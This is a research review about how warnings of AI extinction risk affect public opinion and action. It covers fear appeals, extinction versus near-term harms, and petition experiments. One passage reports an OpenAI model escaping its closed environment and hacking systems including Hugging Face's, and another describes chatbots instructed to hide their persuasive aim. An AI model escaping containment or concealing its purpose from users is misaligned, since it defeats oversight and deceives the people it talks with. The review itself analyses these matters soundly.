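Yet the results for vaccines are mixed. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (Limbu and Huhmann, 2024) reviewed 54 articles. Of the 38 studies that measured intentions to get vaccinated, 18 found a clear increase. Only one study in the review measured whether people got the vaccine. Its researchers showed people a flipchart about tetanus, with or without frightening content, and uptake was the same in both groups.

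Counting how many studies reached a clear result can make an effect look weaker than it is, because small studies often miss real effects. Many of the studies also compared two ways of wording the same advice, such as "you will stay healthy if you get the vaccine" and "you may fall ill if you don't", which is a much milder contrast than a frightening message against a calm one. Still, the review offers little encouragement to American campaigners, since fear appeals clearly raised intentions in a third of the American studies, compared with seven in eight of the Chinese ones. Only one result in this literature concerns whether frightened people actually get vaccinated. It showed no clear effect, and it would be unfair to generalise from it.

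Road safety campaigns provide some real-world evidence. According to research that Simpson describes, fatal crash rates in New Zealand fell among women under 35 and men aged 35 to 54 after a frightening advertising campaign, but not among young men, its main target. In the Australian state of Victoria, road deaths dropped by nearly half between 1989 and 1992 during a similar campaign. But the government was also paying for speed cameras and compulsory breath tests, and the threat of losing a licence may have reduced deaths more than the advertisements did.

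### Does fear make people look away?

If Janis and Feshbach were right, the most frightening messages should do worse than moderately frightening ones. Tannenbaum's team tested this in 21 samples from studies with at least three levels of fear. High-fear messages did 0.05 SD worse than moderate-fear ones, with a plausible range from 0.34 SD worse to 0.24 SD better. Raising fear past a moderate level didn't help on average, though a modest benefit or harm remains possible.

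Averages can hide exceptions. *Misinformation lingers in memory*, a study of ways to correct false beliefs about vaccines, describes an earlier experiment in which parents saw pictures of sick children meant to show the danger of refusing vaccines. The pictures strengthened parents' belief that vaccines cause autism.

The timing of fear within a message may matter as well as the amount. In a study of meningitis warnings that Limbu and Huhmann describe, a rise in fear followed by a fall predicted whether people later checked their vaccination status. This fits the idea that relief helps persuade people, and that a message is less persuasive if it ends at its most frightening point.

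Evidence for the avoidance described in Witte's model is mixed. Moussaoui and colleagues adapted a Red Cross online course on preventing heart disease, cancer and similar illnesses, and randomly assigned 230 people, mostly in Mexico, to one of three versions. One contained only the threat, another added practical advice before it, and the third added the advice after it. Intentions to live more healthily did not differ between the groups, though a study of this size would have missed a small effect. People who pushed the threat out of mind had weaker intentions to change, as the model predicts. But contrary to the model, people with a stronger sense of efficacy were more inclined to deny the threat.

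People can resist a warning and still act on it. In a four-country study of cigarette labels, smokers who resented being pressured were slightly more likely to try to quit. Resentment and avoidance may sometimes be signs that people have taken a warning seriously.

It is also uncertain whether fear itself causes the effect. Researchers asked participants how afraid they felt in only 71 of the 248 samples in the 2015 analysis. Frightening messages can also provoke disgust or anger and give people new information, and any of these might explain some of the effect.

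### A frightening article and a hopeful one about AI

Johanna Roniger applied these ideas to AI in her Oxford master's dissertation. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles, which she wrote to be comparable. All three explained that future AI systems might cause a catastrophe, either because bad actors misused them or because people lost control of them. The fear article discussed only the risks, the hope article described promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope. Her study had a control group, so it is better evidence that an article can change views about AI than most of the before-and-after surveys are.

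The fear article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. In the control group, 2% of people rated the existential risk from AI "extremely high", the top of a 7-point scale, compared with 9% of those who read the fear article. If the groups were equal in size, that is a difference of about 20 people in a group of 300. The fear article also cut the share who rated the risk "extremely low" to a third of the control group's.

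Readers found the fear article less credible than the others, which limited its effect on perceived risk. Under Witte's model, some of them may have been protecting themselves by doubting the source. Or they may have noticed that the article was one-sided and sensibly trusted it less. Roniger's data can't distinguish between these explanations.

She asked about two policies. The fear article produced the most support for one of them, a six-month pause in some AI development. All three articles raised support for the other, a federal agency that would regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Average support for the agency was highest among readers of the hope article, but the three articles did not differ significantly. Readers of the hope article were more likely to think that regulation would work, and people who thought so tended to support the agency more. More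 frightened readers also tended to support it more, so the hope article did not raise support by reducing fear.

The study is too limited to show that campaigners should use fear to win support for a pause and add evidence of efficacy to win support for regulation. Roniger used one article per tone, so any other difference between the texts, such as a clumsy paragraph or a persuasive example, could have produced the results. She randomly assigned the articles, but not the emotions people felt or their faith in regulation. Someone who already favoured regulation may have been readier to believe it would work. She also says she tested too many things without firm hypotheses, which makes chance findings more likely, and she had not published the dissertation when she described its results.

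The study also did not measure behaviour. Readers of the fear and hope articles were more likely than the control group to say they would look for information about AI risk or start a conversation about it within six months, but the differences were small and Roniger did not check whether anyone did so. Respondents could support a pause in the survey without having to do anything more, so those who felt helpless had no reason to avoid the question.

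### What efficacy could mean when no individual can avert the danger

Quitting smoking reduces a smoker's own chance of lung cancer, but writing to a legislator about AI barely changes a citizen's own chance of dying in a catastrophe. Because the letter is easy to write, the citizen may have plenty of self-efficacy, the belief that they can take the action. They lack response efficacy, the belief that the action will reduce the threat, which is the kind of efficacy that made fear appeals more effective in Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis.

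Fear appeals about the environment and society are the closest to warnings about AI risk, because one person's actions barely change the danger. In the same analysis, their average effect on intentions and behaviour was 0.06 SD, compared with 0.55 SD for cancer. Tannenbaum and colleagues found a larger average of 0.24 SD for such topics, but they also counted attitudes. The 0.06 and 0.24 figures each come from fewer than 15 comparisons, but they are consistent with the worry that fear about a shared danger changes what people think more than what they do.

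For a shared danger, response efficacy depends on three beliefs: that the policy would reduce the danger, that a campaign could get the policy adopted, and that one's own contribution would make some difference to the campaign. A person can be sure that an international treaty would work and still see no point in marching for it. Roniger's hope article mainly addressed the first of these beliefs.

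An example with invented numbers shows why the third belief is so difficult. Suppose a treaty would cut the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points, and a campaign of 100,000 people would raise the chance of a treaty by one percentage point. The campaign would then cut the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, or one in a hundred million per member on average. As protection for oneself, this is worth less than fastening a seat belt. But the same reduction applies to eight billion people, so each member saves 80 lives on average, and joining can seem worthwhile to someone who is thinking of everyone's survival and not just their own.

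A campaign could therefore describe efficacy in terms of what a group can achieve and whom it would protect. It might report, if true, that calls from constituents had changed a legislator's vote, or ask for a single phone call instead of open-ended activism. People also join movements out of duty, anger or loyalty to friends, and they can do so without believing that their own presence is decisive. Witte's model assumes that people act to protect themselves, so it explains little about these motives.

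MIRI rates its own policy work as very unlikely to succeed, so it can't truthfully offer the public much response efficacy (confidence that the proposed action will work). If it describes both the danger and the odds of success as it sees them, Witte's model predicts that people will reject the message. Overstating the odds would damage its credibility, which Roniger found also matters.

Researchers could test this by giving people a more or less frightening account of AI risk, each paired with strong or weak evidence that public pressure changes policy. They could then count how many people contact a representative or give money. None of the experiments on AI warnings has used this design, although a climate trial in 63 countries measured effort as well as opinion. The model also predicts that fear will work better on people who can do something about the danger. A senator who can introduce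 a bill, or an executive who can delay a product, has more response efficacy than any member of the public, and so less reason to avoid thinking about the danger.

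## Do warnings of extinction work better or worse than warnings of nearer harms?

When Americans compare messages about AI side by side, they say that warnings about jobs and children would be more likely to make them act than warnings about extinction. There is little evidence that these warnings actually lead to more action. Extinction warnings raise concern about extinction and don't appear to lower concern about the harms AI causes now.

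### How bad people think extinction would be

Many people who campaign against extinction think it far worse than any other disaster, because it would end humanity's future as well as kill everyone alive. Most other people don't see it that way until someone points this out. Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), using a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills 100%. A large majority ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked this group whether the step from no deaths to 80% was worse than the step from 80% to 100%.

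Counting only deaths, the first step is four times as large as the second. But survivors of the smaller catastrophe could rebuild, so someone who cares most about humanity's future should say that the second step is worse. Few people did, unless the researchers changed the scenario:

| Version of the scenario | British participants who thought the last 20% was the worse step | American participants |
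|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| A very long and happy future if humanity survives | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and his colleagues conclude that people think mainly of the immediate victims. Participants paid more attention to what would be lost for good when the victims were zebras or when nobody was killed. The reminder's effect probably overstates how easily people change their minds, because the reminder told participants that humanity would have no future if everyone died, which hinted at the answer. The researchers also recruited people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. In the basic version, 24 of the 28 who gave the expected ranking thought the last step was worse. Activists may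 therefore see "everyone dies" as a different kind of disaster from "billions die", while their audience sees it as a somewhat larger one.

People want to prevent extinction, but they give other problems higher priority. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked 185 Americans whether reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority, and 63% agreed. When another 251 Americans ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The rankings were more spread out than they would have been if people had placed extinction at random, which means that many put it near the top or near the bottom. A campaign that needs a committed minority therefore has more potential supporters than the average rank suggests.

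The typical American in the study put the chance of extinction this century at 5% but said it would have to reach 30% to become the top priority. The warnings researchers have tested raise estimates by a few points, so they would leave such a person well short of 30%. Hopelessness doesn't explain the low ranking, since 92% of participants thought humanity could reduce the risk.

Coleman's team then tried to lower the 30% threshold. Concern usually grows much more slowly than the number of victims, a tendency psychologists call scope insensitivity. To counter it, the team first asked half of 1,000 participants how likely the death of a city of one million people would have to be before preventing it became the top priority, then asked the same about extinction. The median threshold for extinction fell from 20% to 9.5%, but people gave extinction no more priority over healthcare, education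 and other current issues than the control group did. In another experiment, a short course on multiplying an event's probability by its stakes didn't change priorities either. Both experiments asked about extinction in general, not AI, but they still give campaigners reason to doubt that someone who accepts the numbers will change their priorities accordingly.

### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

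Critics worry that warnings of extinction distract from damage AI is already doing. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive and asked for serious discussion of "actual risks" instead. *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes the editorial.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of catastrophe distract individual readers from AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, all American except for 1,500 Britons in the second. One group read the headlines and opening lines of five news items about AI as a catastrophic threat. A second group read about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the writing similar across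 groups, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of *The New York Times*.

The extinction headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which ratings rose by 0.31 points, but that rise could be due to chance once the researchers allowed for the number of hypotheses they tested. Because the control group read nothing, some of the increase in ratings may come from participants guessing what the researchers wanted.

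Concern about present harms mostly stayed level or rose slightly. In the first experiment, extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms by 0.18 points out of five. The only sign that extinction warnings distract from present harms came in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower out of ten. That drop was just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and the larger third experiment found no such drop.

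Participants in the third experiment thought present harms were much more likely than existential ones, but rated the two about equal in impact. This would be strange if they had compared everyone dying with biased software. The equal ratings fit the finding that people don't treat extinction as a separate category, although participants may also have rated anything that sounded serious highly.

Surveys that ask people to rate extinction and nearer harms separately can only partly settle whether warnings of extinction are a distraction. A respondent can rate both dangers as serious, but newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI systems as if they were human, accepts that the survey result counts against distraction in individuals, but leaves open how talk of extinction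 affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Critics who argue that it distracts institutions also need evidence of causation. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the claim that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment, and suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT led to the investment, which then led to the worry.

Gilardi concludes in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that public debate shouldn't be "either-or". His results support that view as far as readers are concerned, but they don't show which kind of warning does more to win support or prompt action.

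### Jobs and children against extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues compared the two kinds of warning directly. They surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 about 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the ones that would make them most and least likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. This method, maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating every message highly.

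Messages about jobs did best, and messages about children did nearly as well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and messages about existential risk did worst. Existential risk ranked last or second-last of the six themes in most demographic groups, and fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the order. The choice of messages is a bigger problem, because only three represent each theme and one bad message can pull down the theme's score. This happened to mental health, where one message read: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without that message, the theme's score rose to the middle of the scale. Better wording might raise extinction's score too, though the theme's poor results across so many groups suggest that wording isn't the whole problem.

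The method also produces only relative scores, so one of the 18 messages would come last even if all of them, or none, would prompt people to make a phone call. The survey had no control group, and it asked people to predict their own behaviour, which they do poorly. In the focus groups that Trippenbach's team describes, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected their own job to politics. They thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. Jobs scored highest in the survey, but people may therefore worry about them without demanding a law.

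The authors work in advocacy, which gives them a reason to look for a message that works. But they have no obvious reason to want warnings of extinction to do worse, since they take that danger seriously and hope that campaigns about nearer harms will help prevent it.

### Three explanations for extinction's poor showing

Trippenbach's team offers three psychological reasons why people don't respond to warnings of extinction. They admit that they are applying findings from other fields and have no direct evidence about AI.

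Their first explanation is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, people who are reminded that they will die become defensive and cling to their existing view of the world. The team cites a 1989 experiment on how reminders of death affect reactions to people who violate or uphold cultural values, and another on how consumers respond to brands. Neither comes close to testing whether people ignore a warning about a danger they could help prevent. Research on fear appeals suggests the opposite, because messages about cancer, which also remind people of death, had some of the largest effects on intentions and behaviour. The team's own results also fit the theory poorly, because topics involving death did well. Weapons of mass destruction drew a stronger response than existential risk, and the strong response to messages about children came in large part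 from news of teenagers who killed themselves.

Their next explanation is that people underestimate exponential growth, so they struggle to believe that AI could improve quickly enough to become dangerous. Experiments since the 1970s support the existence of this bias in general. But fast progress in AI also threatens jobs, so the bias should weaken warnings of unemployment as well as warnings of extinction. It could explain why someone thinks an AI takeover is decades away, but not why warnings of extinction do so much worse than warnings of unemployment.

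The lack of personal reference is a more promising explanation. People can imagine losing a job, while an AI takeover resembles nothing they have lived through. But the studies behind this explanation found only that people remember information better when they relate it to themselves, which doesn't establish that they will sign a petition about it. The team also has to explain why *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, succeeded with an equally vast danger. They answer that everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima and millions remembered the Second World War. That may be right, but the film also showed its audience what the danger would look like, and a film about AI could do the same.

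### What people searched for

Trippenbach's team also examined Google search data from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence statement, but stayed far below searches for "AI suicide". The British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 had little effect on searches for "AI extinction". Searches for "AI suicide" rose after news of three deaths linked to chatbots: a man in Belgium, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III in Florida and 16-year-old Adam Raine in California. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until the Raine story broke in August 2025.

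The last of these facts suggests that a story about one boy made people curious about laws when years of extinction warnings had not. But it is a single event. Raine's death also led to a lawsuit and drew policymakers' attention, so people may have been looking up news about regulation rather than demanding it. "AI extinction" is also an odd search term, and someone alarmed by the 2023 statement might have searched for one of its signatories or for "is AI dangerous" instead.

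The comparison is also uneven because extinction warnings are about something that hasn't happened, whereas three people had already died and reporters could describe them. A fairer test would compare extinction warnings with predictions that chatbots might one day drive teenagers to suicide. It would also be useful to know what happens when campaigners can point to a real incident of an AI system escaping control.

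### From present problems to future ones

Such an incident occurred while the research firm Engagious was running the focus groups mentioned earlier. Its first script, in July 2026, supported the case for catastrophic risk with quoted warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. Then details emerged of how an OpenAI model had escaped its closed environment and hacked other systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In its August script, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with this story. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. The firm reports that dangers that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible.

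The script that Engagious recommends uses the incident to connect current problems to catastrophe, and ends with specific regulations. The firm expected this order to work before the sessions began, and it doesn't report testing any other. So the sessions don't show that a script opening with catastrophe would have failed.

The focus groups can't isolate the effect of the Hugging Face story either. The firm also changed other parts of the script between rounds, replacing the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising, and admitting that the danger sounds like Hollywood. Participants also hear one another's reactions, so one horrified person can influence the rest. Focus groups can help explain why an argument fails to persuade; in this case, users didn't believe AI was making *them* dumber. But they can't show what share of the country would agree, or whether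 participants still cared a week later.

The choice of incident may matter more than the order of the warnings. A machine that breaks out and attacks other computers is both a present event and a small example of what extinction warnings predict, so it gives people something concrete without changing the subject to unemployment.

### Making a distant risk feel close

Psychological distance is how remote an event seems, whether because it is far off in time or space, is unlikely, or would happen to other people. Extinction by AI can seem distant in all these ways, and campaigners often assume that people would support action if the danger felt closer. Earlier experimental attempts to reduce this distance had inconsistent effects on attitudes and behaviour.

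Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The As-If Machine*, built an AI system that helps people write stories about how a future event might affect their own lives. Participants first describe their circumstances, and the system uses these to write an opening, predict how the event would affect them, and plan a plot. They then write for six or seven minutes while the system suggests short continuations. One experiment, with 1,007 people, was about waiting 14 months for a medical specialist because of cuts to science funding. The other, with 894, was about a cyberattack on satellites. In each experiment, one comparison group read an expert-written story on the same topic, and another used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

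| Effect of the personalised story | Science funding | Satellite attack |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, compared with the written story | 0.36 SD | 0.38 SD |
| Closeness, compared with unrelated writing | 0.80 SD | 0.90 SD |
| Policy attitudes, compared with the written story | 0.16 SD | 0.54 SD |
| Policy attitudes, compared with unrelated writing | 0.10 SD (could be chance) | 0.67 SD |

The writing made both risks feel closer by nearly the same amount, but it changed attitudes to satellites much more than attitudes to science funding. Ashkinaze's team thinks people had already made up their minds about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage and divided people more by ideology. The two experiments also used different questions to measure attitudes, which may explain part of the gap. The team asked these questions straight after the writing and did not measure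 behaviour.

It isn't obvious which of the two topics AI risk resembles more. AI is constantly in the news, like science funding, but few people have thought much about how it might cause extinction. Kestin and Soares found the largest shifts among people new to the arguments, which suggests that many people's views on extinction are still easy to change. If so, the satellite result is the better guide, at least until AI risk becomes as partisan as science funding.

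Participants' complaints show two problems with trying this for extinction. Some found the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable", and a story in which everyone dies would be even harder to believe. Others became so absorbed in their own predicament that they lost sight of the policy, a problem that made up about 13% of the substantive complaints in the science experiment. A personal story also encourages people to think about immediate victims, but British and American participants in Schubert's study were more likely to see extinction as uniquely bad when they thought about the distant future. Campaigners may therefore have to choose between making the danger feel close and explaining why they think it matters so much.

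A warning about a more distant harm can still be concrete. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, a forum post about a test of messages, recommends analogies that are easy to picture. For example, AI systems that can do human work could earn money, rent more computers and grow into a "population" of billions. Trippenbach's survey can't show whether messages about extinction did worse because extinction is far away or because the messages were abstract.

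### Would support for nearer harms carry over to extinction?

Those who favour starting with nearer harms hope that worries about jobs and children can make AI a higher priority for voters and so force politicians to act. Trippenbach and colleagues expect the resulting laws to be useful beyond their original purpose. Public anger about chatbots and suicide could lead to compulsory testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, and regulators could later use the same powers against catastrophic risks. They cite environmental policy as a precedent, in which separate worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy merged into one lasting agenda.

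The objection is that people who join a campaign about jobs may want action only on jobs. A legislature could respond to the suicides with age limits and parental controls, which would do nothing to stop a company from building a system it can't control. Trippenbach's team concedes that campaigns might stall at such measures, and that symbolic laws could calm the public without making regulators any more capable. The environmental comparison doesn't remove this worry, because cleaner air is a visible benefit in itself, while protection against a takeover would have to come from rules whose success nobody would notice.

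The objection is more serious for some policies than for others. In the first round of the Engagious groups, people supported all six proposed interventions, including government testing, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch", whether or not they feared a catastrophe. If that holds in a representative poll, campaigners for these measures don't need to persuade anyone that AI could kill everyone. But the worldwide halt that MIRI wants would require people to give up benefits they value to avoid a danger they have not seen. Worries about homework or call-centre jobs seem unlikely to make voters accept that. The groups do offer a small exception. Some conservative men feared that China would ignore any limits the United States set for itself, and most of these men supported a binding international agreement.

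If an organisation recruits people to protect children from AI and later reveals that its real concern is extinction, those recruits may feel used. An organisation that mentions both concerns from the start avoids this problem, and Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that mentioning extinction won't make readers care less about present harms.

Hoes and Gilardi's design, which had separate groups read about extinction and about present harms, could be adapted to test the objection. A new version could add a group that reads about both, and ask everyone separately about child-safety rules, compulsory testing and an international halt. If people who read only about present harms supported the first two policies but not the halt, campaigners who want a halt would have to talk about extinction.

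## Does a changed belief lead to action?

Making people more worried about a danger changes what they do, but usually less than it changes what they say they will do. Easy acts such as signing a petition can become much more common after a short conversation. Acts that take money or effort barely change, and some messages may discourage them. The largest experiments are about petitions and climate change, so applying their results to AI takes some guesswork.

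### From worry to intention to behaviour

People who intend to do something are more likely to do it. McDermott (2016) reports an average correlation of 0.53 between intention and behaviour, so differences in intention account for 28% of the differences in what people do. But part of this correlation may have other causes. Someone who has marched in a protest before probably intends to march again, and also has friends who will bring them along. To find out how people behave after a campaign changes their intentions, researchers have to change intentions in a randomly chosen group and then observe what people do.

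Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, pooled 47 experiments of this kind. On average, the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36, a little over half as much. If the results follow a bell curve, about 75% of the treated people intended to do more than the average untreated person, but only 64% did more.

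*Does heightening risk appraisals change people's intentions and behavior?* (2014) pools only experiments that succeeded in making people think a threat was more likely or more serious, or feel worse about it. Intentions rose by 0.31 SD and behaviour by 0.23 SD. These figures therefore apply to warnings that raise concern. Most people who read a short argument about AI risk don't change their estimate of the danger, so the average effect of such arguments on behaviour is probably smaller.

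The same analysis confirms that efficacy matters. When experiments raised response efficacy and self-efficacy along with the sense of danger, intentions rose by 0.98 SD and behaviour by 0.45 SD. These increases are about three times the overall effect on intentions and twice the overall effect on behaviour. A campaign that judged its messages by people's intentions would therefore overestimate how much raising efficacy changes behaviour.

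Intentions may not show which of several messages works best. *Self-affirmation and responses to health messages* (2015) pools studies in which people thought about their own values or strengths before reading a health warning, an exercise meant to make them less defensive. The exercise influenced both intentions and behaviour, but the size of its effect on intentions did not predict the size of its effect on behaviour.

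### A chatbot and a real petition

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, looked for the same mismatch in politics. They recruited 14,779 UK adults for two experiments, one in September 2025 and one in March 2026. Each participant chatted for about seven minutes with an AI system such as GPT-4.1 or Claude Opus 4.6. The system tried to persuade about four in five of them to sign one of eight real petitions, and was instructed not to reveal this aim. The rest, a control group, discussed a neutral subject such as recycling or artificial sweeteners.

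Each experiment used eight petitions, and six appeared in both, so there were ten in all. They included calls to protect trees, improve the lives of mother pigs and change the voting system. The one closest to warnings about AI was a Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament petition to stop the risk of nuclear war. It appeared only in the first experiment, where the results were fairly consistent across petitions.

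After the chat, everyone could sign. To do so, they had to go to a separate page, type their name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organisation, and press a button. The researchers counted only the people who completed every step.

| What participants did | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 points | +19.7 points |
| Directed charity money to the petition's organisation | +11.3 points | +6.1 points |
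| Gave part of their own bonus | +£0.08 | Not measured |
| Clicked a screen up to 100 times to raise money | +2.3 clicks | Not measured |

The effects were large for acts that required almost nothing from participants, such as signing a petition or choosing which charity received money, but small when participants had to give something up. Bonuses ranged from 50p to £4, and the conversation added 8p to the average gift. The extra clicks raised about 7p per person, but that effect was no longer statistically significant once the researchers left out a petition on child poverty.

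Participants in the control group could also sign, but no chatbot had spent seven minutes steering them toward signing, so the comparison measures the combined effect of the arguments and the request. The request alone might account for much of the difference. A trial could separate the two by having some chatbots ask for a signature without giving reasons.

Human campaigners might not do as well. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI systems changed political attitudes more than expert human persuaders did. But that comparison concerns attitudes, and in Hackenburg's experiments, effects on attitudes poorly predicted effects on signatures.

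### Changing opinions and getting signatures

In the second experiment, Hackenburg's team compared eight strategies for the AI system to use when arguing. One was to give facts and expert findings about the issue, and another was to give evidence that individual actions have measurable results. Others were to stir up empathy and outrage, help the participant plan when and how to act, or lead them through a series of small commitments. Two more were to appeal to the participant's self-image and to the regret they might feel if they did nothing. In the last strategy, the system could choose how to mix the other seven.

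Every strategy increased signing. The mixture raised it by 23.7 points, planning by 21.2 and small commitments by 20.6. Facts about the issue were among the best ways to change people's opinion of the petition, but they raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. In the first experiment, a similar set of factual instructions raised support for the petition by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 SD for other instructions, but both sets of instructions produced about the same number of signatures.

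In both experiments, the versions of the conversation from which people said they learned the most also changed their attitudes the most, with correlations above 0.8. But the correlations between learning and signing were slightly negative and could easily have been due to chance.

The researchers also checked whether the versions that improved attitudes most increased signing most, and found no sign that they did. The correlation was 0.05 across the 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. These figures are imprecise because there were so few versions. By a standard calculation, a correlation of 0.18 among eight strategies is compatible with a true value from about −0.6 to 0.8. The result for factual arguments is firmer, because each strategy in the second experiment had about 1,000 participants and the researchers had announced beforehand that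 they would test the role of information.

These correlations compare versions of the conversation rather than individual participants, so they can't show whether someone who changed their mind was more likely to sign than someone who didn't. They do suggest that testing ten leaflets for their effect on opinion is a poor way to find the one that will bring in the most signatures. Nearly all the tests of AI warnings have measured only opinion.

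Facts can still be useful to campaigners, since the best strategy beat the factual one by only 7.5 points, less than half of what the factual one achieved. Getting people into the conversation at all may matter more than what is said in it, and Hackenburg's team reach a similar conclusion.

### Persuading opponents and mobilising supporters

One reason for the mismatch may be that opinion and action changed in different people. Hackenburg's team split participants by how strongly they had supported the petition before the chat. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not been strong supporters, while the extra signatures came mainly from strong supporters.

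That makes sense, because an opponent can become noticeably less hostile to a petition and still not want to sign it, while a supporter may need only a reminder and a link. The researchers checked whether supporters' attitudes seemed stable only because they were already near the top of the scale, and found that this did not explain the pattern. The split was exploratory, meaning they had not committed to it as a main test, so the analysis needs repeating.

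If this holds for AI, a campaign has to decide whether it is trying to change minds or to get people who are already worried to act. A debate with a sceptic may persuade undecided listeners without prompting any of them to write to a legislator, while an email asking worried people to phone their representative may produce many calls without changing anyone's mind. A campaign that judged both by the same measure would wrongly count one of them as a failure.

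Belief may still matter despite this pattern. Something must have won the support of the people a short conversation could mobilise, perhaps years of articles, friends and earlier campaigns. Someone persuaded by a warning today might sign a petition next year if asked. Hackenburg's team measured signing straight after the chat, so they could not have seen a delayed effect. A follow-up study could ask people whose support for a petition had grown to sign a related one six months later.

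### What the extra signatures cost

At the second experiment's rate, 1,000 conversations would produce about 197 signatures that the campaign would not otherwise have had. At seven minutes each, the conversations would take about 117 hours, or 36 minutes per extra signature. Participants earned roughly £12 an hour, so their pay alone would come to about £1,400, or £7 per extra signature. At the first experiment's rate of 12.8 points, the same money would buy 128 extra signatures at about £11 each.

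Payment also kept people in the conversation. Outside a survey, many people would close the window once a chatbot started talking about nuclear disarmament, and those who stayed would probably already care about the issue. If one in twenty people accepted an invitation to chat, a campaign would have to invite 20,000 people to hold 1,000 conversations. Using volunteers would save the campaign the £1,400, but recruiting them might cost more.

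Whether £7 is a good price depends on what a signature leads to, which Hackenburg's experiments did not measure. If a petition pushes a government into holding a debate, each signature could be worth far more than that. The signers' email addresses are also useful to an organisation that later wants donors or volunteers, provided the signers remember why they signed.

### Doom messages and tree planting in 63 countries

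Climate researchers have tested how messages affect four steps in a single study, from belief to effort. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of eleven treatments or to a control group that read a passage of literature. One treatment presented facts about the effects of climate change in a style the researchers call "doom and gloom". Another reported the scientific consensus, a third described natural disasters in the participant's country to make the danger feel closer, and a fourth had people write a letter to a child who would read it in 25 years.

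Participants then rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies, and said whether they would share a fact about meat and carbon emissions on social media. Finally, they could do a tedious task, searching screens of numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for one real tree for each page completed, up to eight.

| Outcome | Most effective treatment | Effect compared with the control group |
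|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Making it feel closer | +2.3 points out of 100 |
| Support for climate policies | Letter to a future adult | +2.6 points out of 100 |
| Willingness to share a climate fact | Doom and gloom | +12.1% |
| Trees planted | None | No treatment raised it |

The doom message increased sharing more than any other message, with a plausible range of 9.8% to 14.6% for its effect. But people who read it planted fewer trees than the control group, as did those who read about nearby disasters, wrote the letter, or read an appeal to work together. Across the whole sample, 50.7% of participants completed all eight pages, compared with 53.1% of the control group. If the groups were about equal in size, the treatments reduced the share who finished by an average of two to three percentage points.

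There are two problems with reading this as evidence that frightening people makes them share more and do less. First, participants only said they would share, which is closer to an intention than an act. UVA Darden's *Study Unearths Ways to Bolster Global Climate Awareness and Climate Action* adds that the sharing result covers only people who use social media. Second, participants were offering to pass on a tip about eating less meat, not the frightening text itself.

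The other problem is that the treatments that reduced tree planting also took the longest, and the planting task came at the end. People who had spent several minutes on a treatment may just have wanted to finish the survey. When the researchers adjusted for time, five of the shorter treatments appeared to increase planting, while some of the longer ones still reduced it. This adjustment is less reliable than giving every group a text of the same length, because people who read slowly may differ in other ways from people who skim.

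Vlasceanu's team also suggest that vivid accounts of the danger may have made planting a tree seem futile. That would fit the theory that people avoid a threat when they see no effective response. But the letter and the appeal to work together also reduced planting, and neither dwelt on the danger. Tiredness is a simpler explanation for all four results, though futility may have contributed to some.

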